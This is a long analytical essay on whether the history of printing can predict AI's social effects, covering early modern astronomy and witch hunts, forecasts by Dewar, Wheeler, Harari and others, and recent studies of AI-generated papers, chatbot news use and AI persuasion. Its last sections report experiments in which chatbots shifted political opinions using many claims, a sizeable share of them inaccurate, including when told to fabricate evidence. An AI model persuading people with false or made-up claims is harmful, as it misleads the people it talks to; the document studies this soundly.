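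The census can't identify readers who didn't write in their books, and even an expert can misattribute handwriting. In 1973 Gingerich attributed the notes in a Vatican copy to Tycho and used them to explain how Tycho arrived at his own theory. Gingerich and the historian Robert Westman later showed that the writer was Paul Wittich, a mathematician from Breslau. Many of the notes repeat Reinhold's word for word, so a teacher's handwritten commentary had passed from one printed copy to another.

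Westman's research helps explain these readings. He found that professors and students connected with Wittenberg learned to treat Copernicus as a source of better mathematical models, while rejecting or ignoring his claim that the Earth moves. Tredwell and Barker also note that historians once mistook praise of Copernicus's models for belief in his picture of the universe. Westman could identify only ten people before 1600 who accepted that the Earth really goes round the Sun. Europe had perhaps 50 to 100 professional astronomers at any one time, so even most specialist readers were unconvinced.

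The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin took the 23-year wait for a second edition of Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* as a sign that printing did not speed up the acceptance of new theories. Eisenstein replied that the Prutenic Tables, which were based on Copernicus's work, were widely used by then. Their use shows exposure to his numbers, but an astrologer could use the tables without asking whether the Earth moved. Tycho knew Copernicus's work very well and still put a motionless Earth at the centre, with the Sun going round it and the planets going round the Sun.

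Readers' responses to censorship also varied by country. The Catholic Church suspended the book in 1616, and in 1620 it published a list of changes for owners to make. Most of the copies that were in Italy at the time carry the changes, but very few of those in other countries do.

### Letters, manuscripts and a bonfire

Copernicus first announced his theory in a short manuscript written by 1514. Only three copies are known today, and scholars had forgotten the work until about 1880. This is good evidence for Eisenstein's point that printing helped texts survive. But Rheticus may have learned of the theory from that manuscript, and he had to travel to Frombork in 1539 to persuade Copernicus to publish more. Without the visit, the full treatise might have stayed in a library there.

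Handwriting remained important long after printing arrived. According to the University of Cambridge, letters and lecture notes circulated widely, some readers copied out printed books by hand, and both Tycho and Kepler relied on correspondents to tell them which books existed and to buy or lend them. An astronomer could therefore be unaware of a printed book he needed, even if it was available.

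John Flamsteed became England's first Astronomer Royal in 1675, but by 1700 he had published none of his observations. He considered the work unfinished. Newton and Edmond Halley thought that a state official's data should be public, as King's College London's *John Flamsteed* explains. In 1712 they had 400 copies of his star catalogue printed against his wishes, with Halley as editor. It covered some 3,000 stars and drew on more than thirty years of observation, according to Emma Hill's *‘Sacrifice to Heavenly Truth’*.

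About 60 complete copies reached readers. Flamsteed got hold of most of the others, and in 1716 he burned 13,500 sheets on the hill beside his observatory. Linda Hall Library's *New Acquisition* describes a copy he saved for a colleague, in which he and an assistant marked what was wrong. They struck out positions that Flamsteed thought Halley had invented or taken from preliminary figures, and they moved stars to other constellations. The assistant wrote "falsum est" ("it is false") beside one of Halley's comments, although Halley had described Ptolemy's view correctly and was wrong only about a later astronomer.

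A corrected edition came out in 1725, six years after Flamsteed's death. In a sense this is the process of correction that Eisenstein described, but it took thirteen years, and Flamsteed cared more about destroying the first edition than about sending its owners a list of mistakes. The dispute was also about who had the right to decide when the observations were ready, which a printer could not settle. Phipps, in *Printing practice done by the book*, quotes Johns's conclusion that the quarrel showed how crucial it was to master print, "but also how difficult this was to achieve".

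### Why comparing cities does not help much

There is much less statistical evidence about printing and science than about printing and the Reformation. Dittmar's 2011 study found that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60 percent faster over the next century than similar cities without one, but it measured population growth rather than scientific discoveries. Dittmar's explanation also relies heavily on merchants, who could learn bookkeeping and commercial arithmetic from printed manuals. If he is right, printing spread useful knowledge, but a city could prosper from better bookkeeping without contributing to science.

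Counting discoveries instead of people would raise new problems. Copernicus lived in Frombork, which he called the "most remote corner of the Earth", and read books printed in Venice and Nuremberg. A comparison of cities would count Frombork as a scientific success without a press. The numbers are also very small, since Westman found ten Copernicans, whereas Rubin had 256 Protestant cities to work with.

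### Printing outside Europe

Comparing whole civilisations avoids the problem that books travel between cities. Chinese woodblocks reproduced diagrams as exactly as words, and in 1084 the Song government printed a set of ancient mathematical classics for training officials. Korea's kings had metal type cast from 1403. In the 1430s and 1440s, King Sejong's astronomers built new instruments and compiled a manual for calculating the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets as seen from Seoul. Neither country had a scientific change like that of seventeenth-century Europe.

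This is strong evidence that identical texts and diagrams were not enough, but it doesn't show that they were unnecessary, so it is consistent with Wootton's claim. He calls both the printing revolution and the scientific revolution distinctively European. Elwell, in *Elizabeth Eisenstein's Printing Press*, reports that Eisenstein thought another culture might have used the press for very different ends or suppressed it altogether.

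Politics is one possible reason for the difference. In China, astronomy was mainly the job of a government bureau that produced the official calendar, and some dynasties restricted private study of the subject. In Korea, the court controlled most printing with metal type and usually printed few copies. A scholar in either country could not simply take a rival theory to a printer in the next state, as a European often could. But China and Europe differed in so many other ways, including their schools, religions and scripts, that one comparison can't show which differences mattered. Asking why China did not have Europe's scientific revolution also makes it easy to overlook what Chinese scholars did discover.

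Printed pictures did carry technical knowledge from Europe to China. In the early 1670s the Jesuit Ferdinand Verbiest equipped the imperial observatory in Beijing with large instruments modelled on those in Tycho's books. Craftsmen could build them more than seventy years after Tycho left Hven, which supports the claim that good diagrams mattered.

In the Ottoman Empire, by contrast, Turkish-language printing came late. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by 1493, but Ibrahim Müteferrika's Turkish-language press there did not publish its first book until 1729, and he issued fewer than twenty titles. The evidence is poor for a ban by the sultans, which historians used to blame for the delay. Readers may have been satisfied with the manuscripts that many skilled copyists produced.

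Astronomers in the Islamic world made systematic observations without printing, which is a reason to doubt that its late adoption held back Ottoman science. Ulugh Beg, the ruler of Samarkand, completed a new catalogue of about a thousand stars in 1437. Manuscripts of it circulated among Islamic astronomers, but it was unknown in Latin Europe when Tycho made his own. Printing might have helped the results cross from one language to another.

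Istanbul had an observatory in 1577, where Taqi al-Din used instruments much like Tycho's. The sultan had it demolished in 1580, and a printing press would not have saved it. Tycho lost his observatory too, after he fell out with a new Danish king in 1597, but he found another patron in Prague, where Kepler joined him. Kepler needed Tycho's observations, and most of them were still in manuscript, so printing did little to pass them on at this point.

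### Journals, societies and referees

European scholars gradually built faster ways to check printed claims. The *Journal des sçavans* began in Paris in January 1665. Two months later Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in London, drawing much of his material from letters. A reader who disagreed with an article could have a reply in print within weeks or months. Correcting *De revolutionibus* in a new edition would have meant waiting 23 years. By the late seventeenth century, in Eisenstein's view, the editors of learned reviews were replacing the great printers as leaders of the scholarly world.

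The Royal Society added further checks by keeping a register of discoveries and having fellows report on new books. Societies also brought people together to watch experiments, so a claim no longer depended on one author's word. But the societies were fragile. The Accademia del Cimento in Florence, founded in 1657 to carry out experiments, published a single volume of results and closed in 1667.

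Wootton says the press produced knowledge that had survived inspection by a community of experts, "what we call 'peer review'". That is reasonable if he means criticism in general, but formal refereeing came much later. For its first 87 years, the *Philosophical Transactions* relied mainly on its editor's judgement. The Royal Society took charge in 1752 and had a committee vote on papers, but it didn't begin asking for written referees' reports until the 1830s. *Nature* did not require outside review until 1973.

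Most of the scientific revolution took place without referees, and its first half took place without journals. Copernicus, Tycho, Kepler and Galileo had all died by 1665, when the first scientific journals appeared. Journals and societies can't explain how the change in astronomy began, but they may help explain why it continued when its patrons died or lost interest.

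## How arguments from printing to AI work, and where they fail

People who predict AI's effects from the history of printing usually state only part of their argument. In full, it goes like this:

1. Printing had effect E.
2. It had that effect because of property P.
3. AI also has property P.
4. The conditions that let P produce E exist today.
5. Therefore AI will have effect E.

Suppose somebody says that AI will do to doctors what printing did to priests. E is then a loss of trust in an established authority, and P might be the power to give laypeople cheap guidance. The speaker has to believe that printing weakened trust in priests, that cheap guidance was the reason, and that AI provides such guidance too. The speaker also has to believe that today's patients, doctors and governments are enough like the townspeople, clergy and princes of the 1520s for the same effect to follow.

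Historians' disputes about printing weaken different premises.

| Historical finding | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|
| Estimates of how much a press raised a city's chance of being Protestant by 1560 run from about 10 to 40 percentage points | 1: printing probably had an effect, but nobody knows how large |
| The worst witch trials began more than seventy years after the *Malleus* appeared, and Italy had more cities with presses than Germany but far fewer trials | 1: printing may have had little effect |
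| Careless reprints garbled texts, and readers learned to trust books through guilds, registers and learned societies | 2: the press may not be what made knowledge reliable |
| Chinese and Korean printers made identical copies, and no scientific revolution followed | 4: the property was not enough without other conditions |
| Duke Georg kept Luther's works off Leipzig's presses, and Überlingen arrested visiting preachers | 4: rulers could block the effect |

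Premise 3 is a claim about AI, so no discovery about the sixteenth century can settle it.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 percent. Printing therefore supports the conclusion much less than any one premise might suggest. This doesn't make the conclusion 76 percent likely to be false, because AI could have the same effect for some other reason.

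A forecaster can make the premises easier to defend by describing the effect vaguely. Almost everyone agrees that printing "changed society", but a forecast that AI will do the same is of little use.

### Dewar's forecast for the internet

One argument of this kind is old enough to check. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), James Dewar, a mathematician at the American research organisation RAND, tried to work out where the internet would lead. RAND had paid for four weeks of his time, and he called the result "speculation of the highest order".

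Dewar took premise 1 almost entirely from Eisenstein. He knew that historians disputed her views on the Renaissance and science, but still treated her book as clear evidence that printing had a profound effect. Johns's reply to her came out in the same year as Dewar's paper.

Dewar's version of premise 3 is odd because it attributes different properties to printing and networked computers. He argued that printing was the first true "one-to-many" medium, because one author could reach thousands of readers, and that networked computers were the first true "many-to-many" medium. The two have in common only that each was a breakthrough in communication, so Dewar could conclude only that the internet's effects would be similarly broad and deep.

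Dewar also expected unintended consequences to dominate. Copernicus wanted to help reform the calendar, and the scholar Erasmus wanted to correct the Bible, but each helped start something much larger. He thought it would take decades to see the internet's full effects. These predictions have held up, but it is hard to imagine what could have proved them wrong.

His specific predictions were less accurate. He expected about half of American households to have a computer in 2010 and 30 percent to be online, estimates he had deliberately kept conservative. The real figures were roughly three-quarters and 70 percent. He also wrote that copyright would not work on networked computers. Piracy became common, but copyright survived, and authors and publishers now use it to sue AI companies.

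Dewar's best prediction was of a constantly updated "Internet book" that many people would write together, with links to further reading. Wikipedia began three years later. But he based the prediction mostly on what internet users were already doing, such as maintaining shared lists of frequently asked questions. The history of printing gave him a reason to think that faster correction of texts would matter, but no indication of what form this would take.

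He gave less attention to what he called the dark side. His list of abuses included harassment, junk messages, viruses and people who started arguments for fun, all of which are still familiar. He did not foresee that a few companies would run the places where people talked, or that their software would choose what each person saw.

The weakest part of the paper is its policy advice. Dewar wrote that "those countries that regulated the printing press least gained the most", and concluded that governments should regulate the internet as little as possible. England fits this claim poorly, since it licensed its printers for much of the seventeenth century and still produced Newton's *Principia*. Dewar also said that Islamic empires had suppressed printing, but the evidence for an Ottoman ban is poor. The Dutch regulated printing lightly and prospered, but their country was a rich trading power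 with a weak central government, which could explain both. China is a more recent counterexample, since it has censored the internet heavily while building some of the world's largest technology companies.

*The Present Age of Infomania* (2018), a blog essay, objects that Eisenstein could look back on printing over several centuries, whereas people living through a change can't easily tell whether it is important. It recommends studying how particular people and places used information, as Ginzburg did with his miller. Dewar and Ang later took a more modest position in *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, writing that Eisenstein's work is mainly valuable for understanding early modern Europe, though they had also found it useful for thinking about internet policy.

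### Hopes of wider knowledge

The hopeful argument is that printing improved knowledge by giving more people access to it, and that AI will do the same. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes this argument in *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024). He writes that cheap printing "picked the lock" on information that priests and the powerful had kept to themselves. He credits it with helping to bring about the Reformation and the scientific method, and expects AI to expand human understanding exponentially.

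Wheeler says that printing distributed ideas, while AI speeds up their analysis. If so, the history of distribution is little help in predicting what faster analysis will do. He thinks the two technologies are both open, because anyone could copy and improve Gutenberg's design, and programmers can do the same with thousands of freely available AI models. This similarity supports a claim about how AI will spread, but not about what people will learn. Wheeler uses it to argue that governments should regulate AI's effects instead of trying to control the technology.

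He also exaggerates how far printing had spread. He says every major European city had a press within fifty years, but Dittmar found that 40 of the 100 largest had none in 1500.

The hopeful argument is weakest at premise 4. A sixteenth-century reader might own a handful of books, so one more could make a large difference. Most people who use AI can already get more text on their phones than they could ever read. AI can still explain a difficult text, translate it or answer questions about it. These may turn out to be great benefits, but they differ from the benefit of printing, which was to end a shortage of copies.

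Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who wrote a book about the age of print, has a different hope. In the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, he compares the American protest movement Black Lives Matter to a reformation, because the internet gave an audience to people the main news programmes had ignored. The comparison fits the internet better than AI, because a pamphlet or a post carries one person's words to others, while someone who asks a chatbot a question doesn't gain an audience.

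Jarvis does not think print alone made knowledge reliable. He says people distrusted print at first and put more trust in people they knew, because anyone could print a pamphlet and readers could not tell where it came from. He also notes that the essay, the modern novel and the newspaper appeared only around 1600. His account gives no reason to expect an equally long delay for AI. Such a delay would put AI's most important uses in the 2170s.

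### Harari and the witch hunts

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari argues against what he calls the naive view of information, that more information will lead people to the truth. *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari and Gardels's interview about the book, goes through his reasoning. Truth takes a lot of work to find and is often complicated and sometimes painful, while fiction is easy to produce and can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. Harari concludes that if people merely flood the world with information, fiction will prevail over truth. To prevent this, he thinks societies need institutions that pay for the work of finding the truth, such as universities, newspapers and courts.

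The witch hunts are Harari's main example from the age of print. *AI futures* (2026), a blog review, quotes his conclusion: "Witch hunts were a catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information." According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he sees another flood of bad information driving out the good today.

He goes further in an interview transcribed by the note-taking service Coconote. He says almost two hundred years passed between Gutenberg and the flowering of the scientific revolution, and that printing's main effects in the meantime were religious wars and witch hunts. In his account, the bestsellers were religious tracts and witch-hunting manuals, while "almost nobody" read Copernicus and Galileo.

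Some of this is wrong. Religious tracts did sell in enormous numbers, but most witch-hunting manuals had only one edition. Even the *Malleus* had fewer than thirty editions in over a century, while printers issued 390 editions of Luther's works in 1523 alone. Copernicus did have readers, as Gingerich's census showed.

Harari's argument from delay is inconsistent. He treats the long gap between printing and modern science as evidence that printing did not produce modern science. But Copernicus published 93 years after Gutenberg, and the witch trials peaked later still, between about 110 and 180 years after Gutenberg. If a long delay is evidence that printing did not cause modern science, it is also evidence that printing did not cause the witch hunts.

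But Harari doesn't need such a strong claim to refute the naive view. He needs to show only that easier access to information didn't stop people from believing something false and murderous. The evidence for that is good. Weyer and Scot both published attacks on the persecution before its worst decades, and neither book ended it. The witch hunts are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will automatically make people better informed, though they don't give us much reason to expect it to cause persecutions.

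Harari's remedy also needs more detail. Courts ran the witch trials, a papal letter appeared in the *Malleus*, and its author claimed a university's approval. These are the kinds of institution supposed to protect the truth. Spain executed few witches because the Inquisition's governing council told inquisitors to be sceptical of the *Malleus*. The important factor seems to have been whether an institution checked the evidence and could overrule local judges. This is close to what Harari elsewhere calls a self-correcting mechanism.

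When he turns to AI, Harari rejects premise 3. He says that a printing press is a tool whose owner decides what to print, whereas AI is an agent that can make such decisions itself. A chapter of *Nexus* is called "How Computers Are Different from Printing Presses". His argument is therefore more a comparison of degree than an analogy. If a passive machine could do so much harm, he reasons, an active one could do more.

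This argument works only if doing more than copying always makes things worse. A press in Speyer would print whatever its owner set in type, including the *Malleus*. Developers can train a chatbot to tell a user that witches do not exist, but they could also train it to flatter the user's suspicions. This makes it harder to say which way AI's effect will go.

Harari's recent example of harm is the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on social media. In *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, he and Sorkin discuss the violence in 2016 and 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. People there posted cooking lessons and sermons on compassion as well as conspiracy theories. Facebook had designed its algorithms to keep users on the site for longer, and, according to Harari, they promoted hatred because it did this best. He compares their power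 to that of the bishops who decided, in the late fourth century, which texts belonged in the New Testament. The example concerns what people are shown rather than how much is produced, and it is a better guide to his worry about AI than the number of copies of the *Malleus*.

In the same conversation he says that nobody can predict how AI will develop over the next five, ten or fifty years. He wants companies to be liable for what their algorithms promote, and he wants AI systems to identify themselves as AI. Above all, he wants institutions that can react to problems as they appear.

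### AI as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also recommend institutions, but they think it is a mistake to see AI as an agent. Large models are AI systems that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text, images or sound. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

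"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" (Farrell et al., 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, usually by simplifying it. A market price, for example, summarizes a great deal about supply and demand but leaves out almost all the detail. Shalizi (2025), a statistician and coauthor of the paper, defines a cultural technology more narrowly on his own site, as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another.

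This is premise 3, the claim that AI has a property in common with print. Farrell and colleagues treat AI's effects as a separate question. They note that a new cultural technology may have limited effects, and they don't know whether AI's will be as great as print's. They use history mainly to find questions, such as whether AI will make culture more uniform or more divided. Large models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, which could push people towards the same ideas. But developers could also build models that represent different points of view and argue with one another.

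*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier paper that Gopnik co-wrote, shows why we can't answer that kind of question by looking at the history of print. It attributes both the best of the American Revolution and the worst of the French Revolution to eighteenth-century improvements in printing. If the same technology had both effects within about twenty years, something other than the technology determined which effect it had.

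Farrell and colleagues emphasise institutions such as editors, peer review and libel law, which limited the harm that print could do. People had to work for a long time to establish them. Johns's history of the London book trade supports this, and so does the slow growth of refereeing. But people also built institutions to control print for their own benefit, including censorship boards and guilds that protected their members from competition. The history of print is a reason to expect a struggle over AI's institutions, but it doesn't guarantee that the useful ones will win.

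In their March 2025 article, Farrell and colleagues wrote that AI systems were very far from being able to investigate the world and pursue goals as people do. That claim is now dated, because AI systems work through long tasks with little supervision. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes them as a channel for old ideas and also a source of new ones, from board-game strategies to scientific results. No printing press has worked through such tasks or produced new ideas. The argument for building institutions still holds, because it would apply to agents at least as strongly as to tools.

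Two of the authors, Farrell and Shalizi, have since become more explicit about forecasting. They write in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that "it is impossible to predict the consequences", but that researchers can study them as they happen.

### Which property carries the comparison

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), three researchers at Google, offer a more systematic way to test these arguments in *AI is (not) the new*. They complain that people compare AI to the printing press without saying which property they mean. The property might be the scale of distribution, the threat to existing authorities or the speed of change, and each would suggest a different policy.

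Qadri and colleagues ask for a description of a technology's site, logic and mechanism. The site is the human activity that the technology enters, such as looking something up. The logic is the principle by which it organises knowledge there, and the mechanism is how the machine carries this out. They then distinguish between structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, and contingent ones, which depend on what people and institutions choose to do.

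Qadri and colleagues compare an index with a language model, both of which people use to find information. An index points to a source, so the reader can see who wrote it. A language model composes an answer from patterns in all its training text, and the sources are lost. They call this loss structural and think that even a system that looks up documents before it answers can only partly make up for it, because the reader still sees a reworded version. That seems too strong for readers who follow the links and check the documents, though many won't.

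The same three questions help with the claim that AI will do to doctors what printing did to priests.

| | Luther's pamphlets | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Laypeople deciding whom to believe about salvation | Patients deciding whom to believe about an illness |
| Logic | A named author makes the same case to everyone | The system composes an answer to one person's question |
| Mechanism | A press makes many copies from one setting of type | A model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text |
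| Structural consequence | Strangers can read, quote and attack the same words | Two patients may get different answers, and neither sees the other's |
| Contingent consequence | Whether the council lets people act on the pamphlet | Whether the chatbot sends people to a doctor |

Luther's pamphlets and medical chatbots both let laypeople get guidance without going to the usual expert. This similarity gives some support to the prediction that patients will question their doctors more. But Luther's readers could gather around a shared text, and a chatbot's users have none, so the Reformation is poor evidence that patients will form a movement. Luther also wrote his pamphlets to turn people against the clergy, while a chatbot's developers may choose to encourage trust in doctors.

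Qadri and colleagues' treatment of printing shows how hard it is to separate structural consequences from contingent ones. They class the split in the Catholic Church as contingent because it depended on translators and princes, and the historical evidence supports them. But they class "perfectly identical texts" as structural, and say that printing permanently ended the drift and error of hand-copying. Early editions fell well short of that, and Eisenstein and Johns disagreed over how much of print's later reliability came from the press itself. Qadri and colleagues accept that the distinction is open to dispute, asking, for example, whether AI's workings are hard to inspect by nature or because companies have chosen not to publish their training data.

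### How a chatbot differs from a press

A printing press copies what somebody has written, while generative AI composes text, so a campaign that wants a thousand different pamphlets no longer needs many authors. This suggests that AI will have a larger effect than printing on the production of text, but not necessarily on belief, because readers' attention was already scarcer than text. AI also removes the shared text that let Eisenstein's scattered readers correct mistakes, because a chatbot may word its answer differently each time, more like a scribe than a printer. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the possibility that models will, over the longer term, preserve today's norms and biases by reproducing them worldwide and so shaping the text that later models learn from. Printing offers no precedent for this, because a press does not learn from what it prints.

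A chatbot can respond to each person's doubts, whereas Luther had to write one pamphlet for everyone. That could make the chatbot more persuasive, which researchers can test by experiment. Menocchio could not ask his books what they meant, and a chatbot might have talked him out of his cosmology of cheese and worms, or helped him develop it. The effect on collective movements may be smaller, since people find it easier to act together when they know that others have read the same thing. Private answers are also harder to rebut, because nobody can reply to millions of conversations they have not seen, while Luther's opponents could buy his pamphlets and reply to them. Farrell and Shalizi add that small differences in the wording of a question can produce very different answers.

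The history of printing is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will last and how well governments can control them, because a company can change its chatbot for every user in a day. Printed mistakes could last for years, as they did in Flamsteed's star catalogue, so AI's errors could do less lasting damage than errors in a book. But being able to change every user's chatbot at once also makes censorship easier. When the Catholic Church ordered owners to correct their copies of Copernicus, few outside Italy did so. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of Chinese models such as DeepSeek, whose developers train them to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Models that people have already downloaded are more like books, because the company can't change those copies.

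When Duke Georg stopped Leipzig's printers from publishing Luther, printers in Erfurt could publish more of his work. A handful of companies run the most widely used chatbots. If they all gave similar answers on some subject, they could influence opinion more than any printer could, but a new heresy would be harder to spread because there might be no rival company willing to carry it. Farrell and colleagues worry that concentrated ownership will also let these companies take most of the profit from other people's writing. Free models reduce the risk, as Wheeler's argument implies, but only if people use them. How much the history of print can teach about AI therefore depends partly on how competitive the AI market becomes.

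AI has also spread much faster. Dewar noted that the telephone took 75 years to reach half of American households. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a billion people now use AI. Scholars had two centuries after Gutenberg to develop journals and learned societies, so AI's fast adoption suggests more disruption before new institutions can catch up. But it does not show that beliefs will change as quickly. Kaufmann thought printing's great cultural change came only after a generation had grown up with it, and the first children to grow up with chatbots are still at school.

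## What has been measured of generative AI's effects on belief

ChatGPT is four years old, so researchers can now measure some of AI's effects directly instead of inferring them from printing. Their best evidence is about what individuals think, which historians of printing seldom know, though they can count pamphlets and Reformation laws. An experimenter can ask people for their opinions, let them talk to a chatbot for ten minutes, and ask again. But outsiders can't see most of the text that AI systems produce, and researchers can't easily tell what large numbers of people have done because of it.

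### Production: the case of arXiv

Most AI-written text appears in private conversations that no catalogue lists, but research papers are easier to count. Scientists post papers on the website arXiv, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports from the site's own figures that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

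If submissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers that month. It received 15,600 or so more than that, which is a rough guide to how many AI might have added. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase, but some of the extra papers are about AI and not necessarily written with it. Avasthi (2026) notes in a blog post that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the same two years.

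On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its screening. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about one percent, compared with nearly three percent at the pace of the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too short to tell.

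Avasthi objects that the hours volunteers can spare now determine how much science enters the record. That is a real loss if the extra papers are good. The number of papers citing works that do not exist is one sign that some are not. According to the news site ChatAI, a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers found that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first weeks of 2026. That is a tenfold increase, though the rate is still below four papers in a thousand. The measure also misses any poor papers whose authors checked their references.

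These figures measure production, as the counts of German pamphlets in the early 1520s do, but the growth is much smaller. None of them shows that scientists' beliefs have changed.

### Exposure: who gets news from a chatbot

The best regular measure of exposure is the *Digital News Report*, an annual online survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The 2026 edition covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based. The share who had used a chatbot for news in the past week rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year. About one in six people under 35 had done so, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. But Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports no increase in the UK or the US.

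These figures probably understate how often people consult chatbots about matters of belief. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe, or whether immigrants commit more crime, may not think of the answer as news. Hendrix writes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the same survey, 44 percent of active users said they trusted AI-generated news, and only 4 percent regularly clicked through to the original sources. That low rate seems to justify Qadri and colleagues' pessimism about links to sources.

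The survey also found that overall trust in news had fallen to 37 percent, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Unlike experiments, the survey gives long-run evidence about whole populations, but it has no comparison group. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, and anything else that happened in those years could be responsible. A better test would be whether trust fell most in the countries where chatbot use grew fastest. Even that pattern wouldn't show that chatbots reduced trust, because people who already distrust newspapers may be the first to turn to a chatbot.

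### Belief: persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, reports the largest experiment on AI and political opinion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, participants' opinions moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

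An average shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by about nine points or that a few people moved by much more. It is not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Someone who goes from 35 to 44 has become less opposed to a policy but still opposes it.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
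|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were about the same size but differed in their later training. A chatbot's advantage over a pamphlet seems to come much more from replying to the reader than from knowing the reader's age or political party.

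Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade someone most, and had the chatbot send that one. This method raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. So a group that wants a persuasive chatbot may not need a large AI company's help, although it would still need to get people to talk to the chatbot.

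The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Another AI model checked 466,769 claims and judged 81 percent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information to persuade people, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

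This experiment only partly supports Harari's view that fiction tends to beat truth. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims seem to have been a by-product of the model making many claims quickly. Still, participants moved towards the model's position even when a large share of its evidence was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using every effective technique would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

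People know more about presidential candidates than about most policies, and their views of candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which few voters had probably thought much about, views shifted by more than ten points. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts.

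Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison favors the chatbots, because a point on a scale of support is not the same as a percentage point of votes, and because the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people ignore most advertisements.

### Belief: the reader's trust in the source

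The AI in Lin's study persuaded participants even though, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, they knew it would try. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested whether such warnings help. Everyone in the experiment read a policy message written by AI. Some saw it labeled as written by AI, some saw it labeled as written by a human, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Support for the policies moved by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. This result suggests that the disclosure Harari wants will not make people much harder to persuade, though they may still be entitled to it.

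Telling people that a chatbot is politically biased seems to make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT used the views of academic economists to try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when participants had reason to think it favoured a political party. So if chatbots acquire partisan reputations, as newspapers have, they may have less influence on people from the other party, including when the chatbots are right.

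Earlier research on conspiracy theories also suggests that evidence helps chatbots persuade people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In a follow-up, the effect largely disappeared when the chatbot had to argue without facts. A chatbot can thus correct a false belief or spread one, depending on who writes its instructions and how accurate its facts are.

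### From nine minutes to a whole society

Changes in political opinion faded faster than changes in conspiracy belief did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the British study retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift. In Lin's American study, about a third remained. These effects are large for a month after one short conversation, but a month is short compared with the decades over which the Reformation took hold.

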